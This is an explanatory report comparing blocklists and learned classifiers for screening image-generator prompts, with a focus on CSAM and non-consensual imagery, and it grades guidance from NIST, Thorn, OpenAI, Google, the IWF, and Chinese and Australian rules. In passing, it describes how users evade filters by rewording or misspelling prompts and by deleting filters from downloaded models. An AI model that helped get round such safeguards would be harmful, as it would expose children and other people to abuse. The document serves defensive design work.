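# Safety guidance for image-generation developers: blocklists, learned filters and what it recommends

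## How image generators are moderated, and who publishes guidance

An AI image generator is a trained model that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Users can often add a photograph for the model to alter. Some people run a generator on their own computer, but many use one that a company hosts, either in the company's own app or inside another firm's product. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports 4 billion images a week across its services in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

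Companies that host image generators forbid some images to comply with the law and others under their own rules. They receive too many requests for staff to read, so most of the screening is automatic. A moderation system includes all the automatic and human checks between a user's request and the image shown. Its developer must decide whether to compare prompts with a list of banned words, which is simpler, or have a trained model judge them.

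Governments, child-protection organizations and AI companies have published documents relevant to the choice between blocklists and learned filters. Some only describe a technique, some recommend it, and a few set requirements for developers. A passing description in a government report can easily be mistaken for an official recommendation.

### One request, start to finish

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for a slightly earlier version of ChatGPT's image generator, describes the checks that a user's request goes through, such as a request to show a friend from an uploaded photograph dressed as an astronaut.

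A language model checks the user's request against OpenAI's policy before the image model receives it. If the request violates the policy, the user gets a refusal instead of a picture. This language-model policy check is one of several kinds of learned filter, which use a trained model rather than a fixed list to decide what to block.

A request that passes goes on to the image system, where a second model examines both the prompt and the photograph. OpenAI trained this model to reason about the user's intent as well as the policy. It has to consider the prompt and photograph together because an edit can be malicious even when neither looks wrong alone. For example, an instruction to remove clothing could be harmless with a photograph of a shop dummy but abusive with a photograph of a classmate.

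OpenAI also checks uploads for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It uses hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Hash matching can find only images that somebody has already identified, so the company also runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, to detect material that may be new.

The generator makes the picture only after that. An output filter then checks the image before the user sees it, because a harmless prompt can produce one the policy forbids.

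The last stage is monitoring use over time, after the user has an answer. For suspected biological misuse, OpenAI combines automated systems with human reviewers and suspends some accounts. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) summarizes a separate procedure for people who try to find child abuse material through ChatGPT. OpenAI warns the user, removes the conversation and imposes a 24-hour pause. If the user persists, it imposes longer restrictions, closes the account or reports the user to the authorities. Records of earlier prompts are useful because one refused prompt reveals little, while forty rewordings of it in an hour suggest that someone is looking for a way around the refusal.

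OpenAI tested its whole image-generation system with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden image that would have reached the user. Of the sexual prompts, only 10.4% led to a harmless picture, the filters blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% got through. These prompts were much harder than ordinary traffic. The test also included no acceptable requests, so it does not measure how often the system refuses them.

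### Word lists, scores and mistakes

A blocklist, also called a keyword filter, is a maintained list of words, phrases or text patterns that blocks any prompt matching an entry. The familiar complaint is that blocklists refuse prompts they shouldn't. The Intercept (2023) reported that Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst in North Carolina, asked the image generator Midjourney for a fun picture of a placenta as a gift for a friend who studies the organ. Midjourney refused the prompt, and Rockwell later found other banned words, including "cervix" and "fallopian tubes".

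A blocklist that contains "cervix" blocks a request for "a labeled diagram of the cervix for a nursing textbook." If the developer deletes the entry, the request goes through, but so does any pornographic prompt that uses the word and matches no other entry. The developer can add longer phrases to separate the two cases, but each addition covers only the wordings that somebody thought of.

A prompt classifier is a learned filter that scores the whole prompt for each kind of forbidden content. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) documents a free model of this general type, which takes text or images and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for every category. To use invented numbers, the nursing diagram might score 0.06 for sexual content and a crude request containing the same word 0.94. The developer sets a threshold and blocks prompts that score above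 it. A threshold of 0.5 blocks only the crude request, while 0.05 blocks both and leaves the nurse no better off than under the word list. A classifier trained on poorly labeled examples could also give every anatomical term a high score, regardless of the surrounding sentence.

Any filter can therefore fail in two directions, by missing a forbidden request or by blocking an acceptable one. Three measures describe how often it does so. Imagine 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are forbidden:

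| | Filter blocks | Filter allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden prompts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable prompts | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of forbidden requests that the filter catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable requests that it blocks, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of blocked requests that were forbidden, here 90 out of 288, or about 31%. So a filter with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate can be wrong in more than two thirds of its refusals, because forbidden requests are rare. With a higher threshold, the filter blocks fewer acceptable requests but misses more forbidden ones.

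A better model can improve precision without reducing recall. OpenAI released a new classifier for CSAM images in November 2026. Newsroom America reports that, in an evaluation on user uploads, the company estimated the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing one while finding roughly the same number of abusive images, which would nearly double precision.

An average can also hide differences between groups. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) cites the breakdown by race that OpenAI published for the same classifier. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups reported. No other developer publishes such figures, so nobody can tell whether rival tools do better.

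### Models that people run themselves

All of these checks require users to reach the model through the company's servers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training and needs to run. Anyone with suitable hardware can then copy them and generate images in private. The developer sees no prompts, keeps no logs and has no account to suspend.

A developer can still supply a filter alongside the weights. The research group CompVis did this for Stable Diffusion, a widely used downloadable generator. Its *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* covers a separate model for recognizing sexual and other unsuitable images. Because the checker is separate, a person who controls the software can leave it out. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a report from the US agency for measurement and technical standards, notes that open-source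 image packages include prompt filters less often than hosted services do, and that users can bypass those filters more easily. Someone determined to misuse a private copy can delete the filter, whether it is a blocklist or a classifier.

NIST describes filtering abusive images out of the training data before a model is released, but also explains why that may not be enough. A model trained on innocent pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults may be able to combine the two. LAION-5B, a very large public collection of images and captions, turned out to contain real CSAM even though its makers had tried to remove harmful content.

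The gap is serious. Thorn and All Tech Is Human's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) reports that offenders who create new abuse images of existing victims work primarily with broadly shared models, which they train further on existing abuse imagery. Advice about prompt filters does little to prevent this. The advice applies fully only where a company runs the model, but that can include a model with published weights, which a company can host on its own servers with every check described above.

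### Why CSAM and NCII take up so much of the guidance

Hosted generators block many kinds of images, including gore, extremist propaganda and some political fakes. But much of the published advice on filtering is about child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent.

The law partly explains this. A company can decide how much blood to allow in a battle scene, but possessing CSAM is a crime in most of the world, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, and the children in the images suffer again each time someone views them. Another reason is the volume of reported material. According to Thorn and All Tech Is Human, reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting line, contained over 88 million files in 2022 and over 100 million in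 2023. Investigators search these files for children in immediate danger, and every realistic synthetic image gives them more to search. Generators also make abuse possible with less skill. NIST lists face- and body-swapping apps, sexual extortion, and fake intimate images of public figures, which disproportionately affect women.

Child-protection tools and institutions also existed before image generators became common. NCMEC maintains lists of image fingerprints, and OpenAI uses its own classifiers together with blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that works against CSAM online. Much of the advice to generator developers adapts methods that social networks and file hosts already used.

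Those methods are less suited to NCII because usually neither the prompt nor the image reveals whether the person depicted consented. The same words may describe a lawful picture of an invented adult or a picture of a former partner made without consent. For this reason, NIST considers keyword blocking less likely to help against NCII.

CSAM filters are also hard to test, because trying to produce CSAM is generally illegal even when the purpose is to check a filter. Developers therefore cannot simply attack their own systems and publish the results. OpenAI could train and evaluate its image classifier on real cases because NCMEC gave it controlled access to the data. Most firms have no such arrangement, and there is little public evidence on how well filters block CSAM, where failures are most harmful.

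Applying the resulting advice to other subjects carries some risk, although Thorn and All Tech Is Human invite readers to consider how their measures might apply to terrorism, disinformation and adult NCII. The acceptable balance of errors depends on the subject. A developer may reasonably accept far more wrong refusals to stop one image of child abuse than to stop one that is merely gory.

### Four kinds of guidance and their authority

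Government technical reports survey what is possible. The main example is NIST's 2024 report, subtitled as an overview of technical approaches. Its section on sexual imagery covers "emerging best practices and potential mitigations," mostly by describing what developers can or could do. NIST includes a disclaimer that mentioning a product does not imply endorsement. Companies are not required to follow the report, but it is useful as a careful account from an organization that doesn't sell filters.

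Child-protection guidance goes further, because companies sign up to it. Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a responsible-technology nonprofit, produced *Safety by Design* with firms including Stability AI, Hugging Face and Civitai. It is written for technical and policy teams to put into practice. OpenAI has publicly committed to its principles. Signing is voluntary, but outsiders can compare a signatory's conduct with its promise. Thorn is not entirely disinterested, because it also supplies detection software to the industry it advises.

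AI companies' instructions for developers who build products on their models mix rules with suggestions, sometimes on the same page. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* begins with obligations, such as never using the company's services to sexualize anyone under 18, and makes developers responsible for their users' compliance with the law. Most of the rest is advice, including keyword blocking, and OpenAI calls its recommendations "a starting point, not legal advice or a universal standard of care." OpenAI still has some leverage, because misuse can disrupt a developer's access. It asks developers to attach a stable identifier to each end user, partly so that one person's misuse is less likely to affect the whole organization.

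Law is the only one of the four that binds a company whether or not it has agreed to anything. Technical standards come close, since a recognized body approves them by consensus, but they generally become compulsory only when a law or a contract adopts them. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* observes that legislators drafted many CSAM statutes before synthetic media existed, and urges them to make clear that the definitions cover AI-generated images. Such a statute sets the result a developer must avoid, but even a strict one can leave open whether to screen with a word list, a classifier or something else.

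## What voluntary guidance recommends about prompt filtering

Where the law leaves that choice open, developers can consult voluntary guidance. There, "some platforms use keyword filters" reports a practice, while "use a keyword filter" is advice. Four grades cover the range:

- Names no technique: the publisher asks for a result, such as detecting abusive prompts, and leaves the method to the developer.
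- Describes: the publisher explains what a technique does or where it fails, without advising anyone to use it.
- Suggests: the publisher offers developers the technique as an option or an example, often with the word "consider."
- Recommends: the publisher tells developers to use it.

Each kind of filter needs its own grade because a publisher can recommend classifiers without mentioning blocklists. The grade reflects only how firm the advice is, not how much evidence supports it or whether it covers the check a developer has in mind. For example, a recommendation to run a classifier on uploaded photographs doesn't cover how to screen the text of a prompt.

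### NIST's two publications

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* covers prompt filtering in about a page, starting with classifiers, which several companies offer. A classifier can grade how explicit content is, from a text about two people kissing to adult pornography to AI-generated CSAM. Its ratings depend on the developer's content policy and on the people who labeled its training examples.

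NIST calls a blocklist "a more simplistic type of input filter." It gives two examples of what to block, commonly known CSAM terms and words about undressing people. The second matters in products that let users upload a photograph.

The undressing example is compatible with NIST's doubts about keyword blocking for NCII if the developer bans the act itself. NIST's concern is that consent is hard to determine, but a company that forbids removing clothes from anyone in an uploaded photograph doesn't need to know whether that person agreed. A list of phrases can help enforce the rule, though it will also block requests to undress a shop dummy.

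NIST finds faults in both kinds of filter. Blocklists handle words with double meanings badly, and users can get around them by changing the spelling or rephrasing. Classifiers can weigh several cues at once, but the people who label their training examples disagree about what breaks the rules, and a good threshold is hard to find. Both kinds need updating as users find new ways to ask for forbidden images.

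Classifiers are the only technique NIST discusses for blocking a finished image before the user sees it. NIST notes that developers have published little about how they train these output filters or what the filters block. Image classifiers may also work better on obvious nudity than on other sexual content. This limits their usefulness against NCII, since many nude images show consenting adults or no real person.

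NIST never tells developers to choose one filter over the other, although it mentions classifiers first and calls blocklists "simplistic." It adds in its summary that none of the techniques in the report is a complete solution on its own. Both kinds of filter therefore get the grade "describes."

Four months earlier, in July 2024, NIST published its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, a table of suggested actions for organizations that build or use generative AI. One of them is to "implement content filters" against harmful or illegal material, including CSAM and NCII. That is firmer than anything in the later report's pages on filtering. The profile leaves the method open, so the filters can be rule-based or use machine-learning models to flag problematic inputs and outputs.

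A rule-based filter follows written rules, and a blocklist is the most familiar example. The guidance firmly advises having a filter, but it uses only "suggests" for both rule-based and learned filters. A company with only a blocklist or only a classifier could therefore cite this action as support.

Other actions in the NIST profile may be more useful to a developer who has already chosen between a blocklist and a learned filter. NIST suggests evaluating the problematic content that users report and using the results in updates. It also suggests using human moderators in settings where AI models perform poorly. A developer who does both has some chance of noticing when either kind of filter is failing.

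### Detection without a chosen method

*Safety by Design*, by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, lists measures for companies to carry out and estimates the impact of each. It rates detecting abuse in prompts and outputs as "significant," the higher of its two ratings, and treats it as something a company can do alone.

Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend that developers with direct access to a model's inputs and outputs detect prompts intended to produce CSAM, uploads of real CSAM, and abusive material the model generates. They don't name a technique. Their definition of "detect" includes both manual and automated methods, so a blocklist, a classifier or a person reading prompts could all qualify. They list decisions each company has to make, such as what precision and recall to aim for, whether to build or buy the detection tool, and how much computing power to use.

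The same publication is more specific about cleaning training data, where it recommends that developers use available tools such as classifiers and hash matching. For products that can screen prompts and outputs, Thorn and All Tech Is Human only refer readers back to the resources for cleaning training data, and they state that listing a resource is not an endorsement. The text does not recommend classifiers for prompts, though a reader could reasonably think Thorn does, because the page it refers to lists classifiers and hash-matching services.

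Thorn and All Tech Is Human also recommend prompt filtering as a fallback for models that are hard to fix. They advise a company to assess whether its own model can produce CSAM, on request or by accident, before hosting it, and to fix the model first if it can. If retraining or editing the model is impractical, they advise keeping it on the company's servers, so that the company can filter prompts and nobody can download the weights. They advise against hosting any model optimized to produce CSAM, regardless of how good the filter is.

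*Safety by Design* does mention blocklists, but in less prominent places, such as a footnote about enforcement. Companies usually enforce their rules against users, with a strike or a disabled account. The footnote adds that they can also act on the model's side, for example by adding a regular expression to an existing safety filter to block prompts that have already led the model to produce abusive material, along with variants of those prompts. A regular expression is a text pattern that can match many variants of a phrase, so a single one could match "undress her," "undress him" and "undress the woman in the photo."

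This is a sensible use for a blocklist. Once a company finds a prompt that gets past its filter, it can write and deploy a pattern to block it the same day, while retraining a classifier takes longer. The pattern doesn't have to anticipate every possible request, because the rest of the filter still applies. However, the guidance gives this use only as an example in a footnote, so it is just a suggestion.

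Keyword lists can also trigger warning messages. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend that companies whose products have a text box show a deterrent message to people who seek CSAM. They leave the choice of triggering keywords or queries, among other decisions, to the company. They rate this measure "incremental," the lower of their two grades. A list that triggers a warning can be somewhat broader than one that blocks, because an innocent user can carry on. False matches are still a problem, though, because few people would want to see a message about child abuse after an ordinary request.

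#### Testing for bias and correcting mistakes

The most demanding advice in *Safety by Design* is to measure how well an automated filter performs across the full range of real-world demographic groups, whichever technique it uses and even if the company bought it from somebody else. Thorn and All Tech Is Human warn that a tool may be more likely to find abuse images of light-skinned children than of dark-skinned children.

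This means calculating recall separately for each group. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abuse images overall, but 93% for a group that makes up nine tenths of the test set and 63% for everyone else. The overall figure is still high because the group with low recall is small. OpenAI's published breakdown for its own image classifier shows a real gap of this kind, with much lower recall for Black children.

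The labels may be one cause. NIST cites research in which most adults saw Black girls aged 5 to 14 as more adult-like than white girls of the same age. If people with that bias label the training images, a classifier could learn to classify some children as adults. Testing the classifier against labels from the same people would not reveal the error.

Thorn and All Tech Is Human say that safeguards should work in every language the generator works in, and that companies should not offer a service in languages where they can't protect users. An English blocklist on a generator that also understands Thai and Polish fails this standard. So does a classifier that nobody has tested in those languages, although its failure is harder to see because it still returns a score for prompts in them.

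Thorn and All Tech Is Human also want companies to be able to correct mistakes. Ideally, they say, a person should be involved when a company uses an automated tool to report content, act against an account or respond to a violation, and users should be able to appeal. Staff can't read every refused prompt, but they could review the cases where a mistake would lead to a user losing an account or being reported to the police.

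The publishers of this guidance have influenced one another. Thorn and All Tech Is Human submitted a version of their text to NIST, which says its report on synthetic content reflects the public comments it received. *Safety by Design* says it builds on two guides from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil-society groups. Thorn also thanks two of that nonprofit's staff, among other experts, for their input. Agreement between these publishers is therefore weaker evidence than if each had worked independently.

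### OpenAI's starting checklist and its later steps

OpenAI's CSAM guidance for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, is a checklist with three parts: prevent, detect, and respond and report. Prevention starts with clear rules, a way for users to report problems, and an identifier that ties each upload to a user. Developers who are "ready to do more" can then consider adding warning messages and blocking or refusing CSAM-related keywords and web addresses. OpenAI directs them to the Internet Watch Foundation to learn more about these keywords and addresses.

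Hash matching and classifiers appear in the detection part of the starting checklist, under an instruction to use accessible detection tools. This does not show that OpenAI ranks learned filters above blocklists, because the advice mainly concerns images and videos rather than prompts. Hash matching applies to uploaded or stored images and videos. The classifiers OpenAI lists mainly find new CSAM in images and videos, although Thorn's Safer can also detect signs of exploitation in text. A developer could therefore follow this advice without checking prompts at all.

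Hash matching uses a list of known material rather than a learned filter, so it is closer to a blocklist than to a classifier. Unlike many matches with a suspicious word, a match with a known abuse image is strong evidence by itself. That may be why hash matching comes earlier, but OpenAI does not explain the order.

Hash matching would do little for a small company whose product makes birthday cards from typed descriptions, with no uploads. There are no user photographs to check, and a newly generated picture is unlikely to match a known one. An image classifier could examine the finished card. Further down the page, OpenAI mentions its free Moderation API, which scores text and images and could screen the description itself. OpenAI says the API is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection, but that developers can use the results to block content, send it to a human reviewer or act against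 an account.

OpenAI's guidance says that developers of products with more exposure to abuse, including image generation and editing, should consider layered detection. This may include hash matching, image classifiers, text signals, keyword detection and the blocking of web addresses. The guidance also advises regular testing to find gaps. It presents these detection measures together for higher-exposure products, but its opening checklist separates techniques into earlier and later steps, so a developer who reads only the checklist could conclude that keyword blocking can wait.

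The page also refers companies to the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual exploitation. Its free Pathways program is especially for small and midsize companies. Eligible companies can apply through it for a license to use PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching technology, so the most concrete help is again for checking images.

#### OpenAI's general safety advice

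A developer who is not thinking specifically about child abuse is more likely to start with OpenAI's *Safety best practices*. Its first item is "Use our free Moderation API." Developers may instead build their own content filter of any kind. The guide does not mention blocklists. This is OpenAI's clearest preference for a learned filter, but the stated purpose is to make unsafe content less frequent in "completions," the usual term for text that a language model writes, and the guide is not mainly about image generators.

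OpenAI also proposes letting users choose from a menu instead of typing freely, which avoids much of the problem. The birthday-card company could offer twenty animals, ten settings and a few styles. A menu lists everything users can request, so they can't get around it with a misspelling as they could with a blocklist, which has to list everything forbidden. But most people use an image generator because they can ask for anything, and a menu takes that away. For a narrow product, it may still be better than either kind of filter.

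In its moderation guide's instructions for checking generated text, OpenAI advises developers to treat the model's scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision." A company might block prompts that score very high, send those with middling scores for review and let the rest through. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so developers may need to adjust their thresholds.

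Seven of the model's 13 categories work only on text, including the one for sexual content involving minors. If a developer submits an image alone, the model returns a score of zero for those seven. A developer who doesn't know this could think the zero means the image is safe, when the model has not assessed it for that category. OpenAI tells developers never to submit known CSAM to the service and not to send suspected CSAM to this model. It offers a separate image classifier to approved organizations.

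None of the 13 categories covers consent or the likeness of a real person, so a developer who allows adult material and wants to prevent non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) needs another check.

### Google's strong recommendation and its scope

Google uses the firmest language of any publisher here. Its toolkit for generative AI developers says that using safety classifiers "is strongly recommended" and that the classifiers should cover all of a developer's content policies. Developers can place them before the model, after it, or both. The toolkit does not mention blocklists.

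Every tool the page names, however, works on text. For example, the Perspective API scores how toxic, threatening or insulting an online comment is likely to seem, and a Google Cloud service checks documents for harmful or sensitive topics. The page does not discuss images, and its example of a refusal is a chatbot's canned apology. Since prompts are text, the general advice can reasonably extend to those given to an image generator, but the page offers no tool for checking finished pictures or uploaded photographs. Even for prompts, the fit is uncertain, because a prompt is written to a machine rather than to another person, and a request for a sexual picture of a child could be polite.

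Google explains how developers whose policies don't match a ready-made tool can train a custom classifier from Gemma, its family of downloadable language models. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.80 with 200 training examples from ETHOS, a public collection of comments labeled for hate speech, and about 0.84 with 800. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, with 1 as a perfect result. A company may therefore need only a few hundred labeled examples to get started. But these scores are for hateful comments and don't measure how well the method would work on image prompts, where violations are rarer and precision would probably be lower.

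Google warns that excessive filtering can itself cause harm, so it tells developers to measure precision and recall, adjust the threshold and look at individual failures, including acceptable requests that the filter blocked. It cites its own Perspective API as an example. When the API first came out, it gave higher toxicity scores to comments that mentioned certain identity groups. Words such as "gay," "Muslim" and "Black" appeared often in abusive comments, and the model had learned to associate the words with abuse.

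A classifier with this fault could refuse "a gay couple cutting their wedding cake" because of one word, just as a bad blocklist would. The developer would have more trouble finding the cause, though, because a classifier has no entry to look up and delete. Google's recommendation is best read with its instructions for testing, because a developer who installs a classifier and never examines its refusals has followed only part of the advice.

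### The Internet Watch Foundation's keyword list

OpenAI refers developers to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) for keywords. The IWF maintains a list of words, phrases and codes that offenders use to disguise and share CSAM. Its analysts test new entries every month before adding them, according to the IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*. The list includes slang from several languages, some of which means something different when translated into English. A developer would struggle to compile such a list alone, because many of the terms look meaningless or innocent to anyone who doesn't investigate abuse.

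Only members can get the list, and they pay IWF a fee that depends on their size and sector. IWF recommends it for moderating chats and forums, filtering search results, and finding files or domain names that need investigation. IWF's examples of companies that use it include image hosts, social networks, game companies and payment services, but not AI image generators.

According to IWF, its analysts make sure that each term on the list returns criminal content. That test suits a search engine, where a coded term leads to existing material. But an image generator may not have learned a code that a few offenders invented last month. Ordinary descriptive words may work better for someone trying to produce an abusive picture, and a list of codes won't contain them. The list would probably miss a lot if it were the only check on image prompts, but a prompt containing one of the codes is still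 a strong reason to look at the account.

IWF says its list of web addresses never over-blocks a legitimate site, because each entry points to one exact location. It makes no such promise for its keyword list, and one of its analysts writes that only an analyst could understand the full context of some keywords. This is a good reason to have experts maintain the list, and also to be cautious about letting software refuse every prompt that matches it.

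In its guidance for AI companies, the IWF gives its list of image hashes more prominence than its keyword list. *Generative AI Model Providers* promotes the hash list, which companies can use to keep known CSAM out of uploads and training data. It mentions keywords only indirectly, as part of the "full suite of services" that members receive. *Global leaders and AI developers can act now to prioritise child safety* names the keyword list as a tool for AI developers, after the hash list and alongside the list of web addresses. The grade for blocklists is therefore "suggests." Neither publication explains how to apply the keywords to image prompts.

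A developer who follows OpenAI's reference to the foundation finds a carefully maintained list but very little instruction. The developer must still decide whether a match should block the prompt, trigger a warning or go to a reviewer, and whether to treat a secret code differently from a term with an innocent meaning.

Some companies can get the list without choosing between the two kinds of filter. Hive, which sells content-moderation tools, has added the foundation's keywords and web addresses to its standard text-moderation model at no extra cost, so customers who think of the model as a learned filter are also using a blocklist.

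### Whether the guidance prefers learned filters

The claim that published guidance prefers learned filters is partly right. Google strongly recommends classifiers, and OpenAI lists one first in its general safety advice. Neither page mentions blocklists or is mainly about images. The preference is much less evident in publications that deal with sexual imagery or child abuse. NIST describes both kinds of filter, and its profile accepts either. Thorn and All Tech Is Human don't recommend a particular technique for detecting abusive prompts, and their specific examples for prompts are a text pattern and keyword lists. OpenAI's advice for image generators includes both kinds of filter.

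None of these publishers tells developers to replace a blocklist with a classifier or to avoid blocklists altogether, and none reports testing the two on the same image prompts. A classifier may well be better for most purposes, and NIST gives good reasons to expect this. But a developer who wants to justify choosing a classifier has to rely on those reasons and on tests from elsewhere.

The firmest recommendations tend to match what the publisher supplies. Google and OpenAI recommend classifiers and offer their own, some of them free. The Internet Watch Foundation promotes lists and charges for membership. The advice may still be sound, since an organization that builds a tool often understands the problem well. But NIST has no filter to offer, which makes its restraint more informative than it might otherwise seem.

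The table gives the grades for advice that a developer could apply to prompts, and notes where a publisher's firmer advice concerns images instead.

| Guidance | Blocklists | Learned filters | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, *Reducing Risks* | Describes | Describes | CSAM and NCII, in prompts and finished images |
| NIST, *Generative AI Profile* | Suggests | Suggests | All generative AI; recommends having a filter of some kind |
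| Thorn and All Tech Is Human | Suggests, as examples | Names no technique | CSAM; recommends classifiers and hash matching for training data |
| OpenAI, child-safety guidance | Suggests, as a later step or one layer | Suggests | CSAM; recommends classifiers and hash matching for images |
| OpenAI, general safety advice | Names no technique | Recommends | Mainly text applications |
| Google, developer toolkit | Names no technique | Recommends | Text tools only |
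| IWF, advice to AI developers | Suggests | Names no technique | CSAM; promotes hash matching first |

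## What laws and official standards require of prompt filters

Most legal duties require a result, such as preventing CSAM, and let the developer choose how to achieve it. China comes closest to prescribing a filter, because its official standards name both blocklists and classifiers.

### China's keyword libraries and classification models

China's binding rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 4 forbids content such as obscenity, the promotion of terrorism and incitement to subvert the state, but doesn't prescribe a filter to prevent it.

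China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, provides technical detail in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, says the document supports the security assessment in Article 17 of the Interim Measures. It became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which the State Administration for Market Regulation published as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) and which took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" in the number means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but its stated purposes include supporting the filing process that many public AI services have to complete.

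Both documents require providers to check what users enter with "keywords, classification models, and other means." A classification model is a machine-learning model that sorts data into categories, such as a prompt classifier. A provider could probably satisfy this requirement with either a classifier or a blocklist alone. The English phrase could mean that both are needed, but the original Chinese text from the State Administration for Market Regulation is closer to "means such as keywords and classification models," and the text's suggested assessment method gives the two as examples.

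The Chinese documents are best known for the numbers they set for a "keyword library," which should contain at least 10,000 entries. It has to cover 17 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values," with at least 200 keywords each, and nine are kinds of discrimination, with at least 100 each. These minimums total only 2,500 entries, so the provider decides how to distribute the other 7,500. Providers should update the library at least once a week.

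These categories are a poor match for the harms that dominate other countries' guidance. Violence, obscenity and pornography are a single risk among the 17, so a library could reach the minimum of 200 with words about violence and none about child abuse. The 17 don't include the misuse of a person's likeness or the invasion of privacy, which are central to NCII, but both are among the 31 risks that classification models have to cover. Neither document sets a minimum accuracy for those models.

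The national standard gives the library's size and update interval as part of preparing for a safety assessment, in an annex labelled as reference material. It says classification models are generally used to filter training data and assess generated content. So 10,000 is not strictly a minimum for the blocklist that screens prompts, though a company that has built such a library would have little reason not to use it there too.

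The duties for training data are more thorough. Providers must filter all of it, including images, before training, by methods that may include keywords, classification models and manual checks. The annex suggests that at least 96% of items should be free of the listed risks in a manual check of at least 4,000 items of each type of data, and at least 98% in an automatic check of at least 10% of the data. The higher threshold for the automatic check makes sense if software misses some material that a person would notice.

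| | TC260 document, 2024 | National standard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on users' input | Required, by means such as keywords and classification models | Required, in the same terms |
| Keyword library | Required; 10,000 entries and weekly updates recommended | 10,000 entries and weekly updates, in the reference annex |
| Classification models | Must cover all 31 risks | Cover all 31 risks, in the reference annex |
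| Repeated forbidden input | Action such as suspension after three in a row or five in a day | Provider sets and publishes its own limit |
| Model output free of listed risks | At least 90% in tests | At least 90%, in the main text |
| Refusals in tests | At least 95% of forbidden requests and at most 5% of acceptable ones | Same figures, in the reference annex |

#### Tests for both kinds of mistake

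The refusal test is the most useful part for a developer choosing a filter because it measures both missed refusals and wrong ones. It sets a minimum recall of 95% and a maximum false-positive rate of 5%. Few rules elsewhere treat a wrong refusal as a failure. The main text of the national standard also requires providers to refuse requests that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and to answer all others.

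A service could still pass while annoying many of its users. If 100 of every 10,000 prompts were forbidden, a service that barely passed would correctly refuse 95 and wrongly refuse 495, so only about 16% of its refusals would be right. It would probably do better in everyday use, because the acceptable test questions concern sensitive subjects such as China's political system, ethnicity, religion and health, while ordinary requests, such as those for birthday cards, are easier to tell from forbidden ones.

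A bigger weakness is that the provider writes the test questions itself, so a mediocre filter will get good results if the questions are easy. The annex calls for at least 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer, updated monthly and covering every language and type of output the service supports. An assessor samples at least 300 from each set.

#### What providers have to file

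The national standard clearly assumes a blocklist only in its section on models that run on the user's own device. Providers must include a security module that reviews generated content with "technologies such as keyword libraries," and they must update those libraries regularly when the device is online. This requirement covers the model's output, not the user's prompts. It also suits text much better than images, since a word list can't check a picture unless other software first describes it or reads the words in it.

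The filing process may put more pressure on companies to keep a blocklist than the standard does. The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a city guide to filing AI models, lists blocked keywords and test questions among the key materials a company must submit, whether it is filing its own model or registering a product built on a model someone else has filed. A company that relies entirely on a classifier would have no blocked keywords to submit. The guide describes filing mainly in terms of language models, although the Interim Measures also cover images.

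Companies must also supply two kinds of test account, one with the extra layer of content review and one without, so officials can send the same prompts to both and see how much the filters contribute. The provincial cyberspace office tests the service and passes the application to the national office for another review.

The system is still in use. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records that 48 services completed filing in January and February 2026, and 46 applications or functions completed registration. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation of the national standard, is unsure how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release models.

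Even the 2024 document let a provider use a method other than the one in a provision if it explained the method and supplied proof that it was equally effective. The provider, or an outside agency it hired for the assessment, still had to mark the provision as unmet and conclude that the service only partly met the requirements. Falling short of a recommended number, such as 10,000 keywords, did not affect the overall result.

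### Australia requires prevention and leaves the method open

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has written binding duties specifically for image generators and similar services. They are in its *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), which took effect in December 2024. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the standard as in force in its original version.

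Providers' main duty is to have systems that "prevent generative AI features from being used" to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Their systems must also be able to "detect automatically and take appropriate action" on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in training data, user prompts and outputs. The definition of CSAM includes material that describes child sexual abuse, so the text of a prompt can itself be CSAM.

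A note to this duty says the technologies "may include using hashing, key word lists, classifiers or other safety technologies." Developers may therefore use blocklists or learned filters, but they don't have to use either as long as the system prevents the material.

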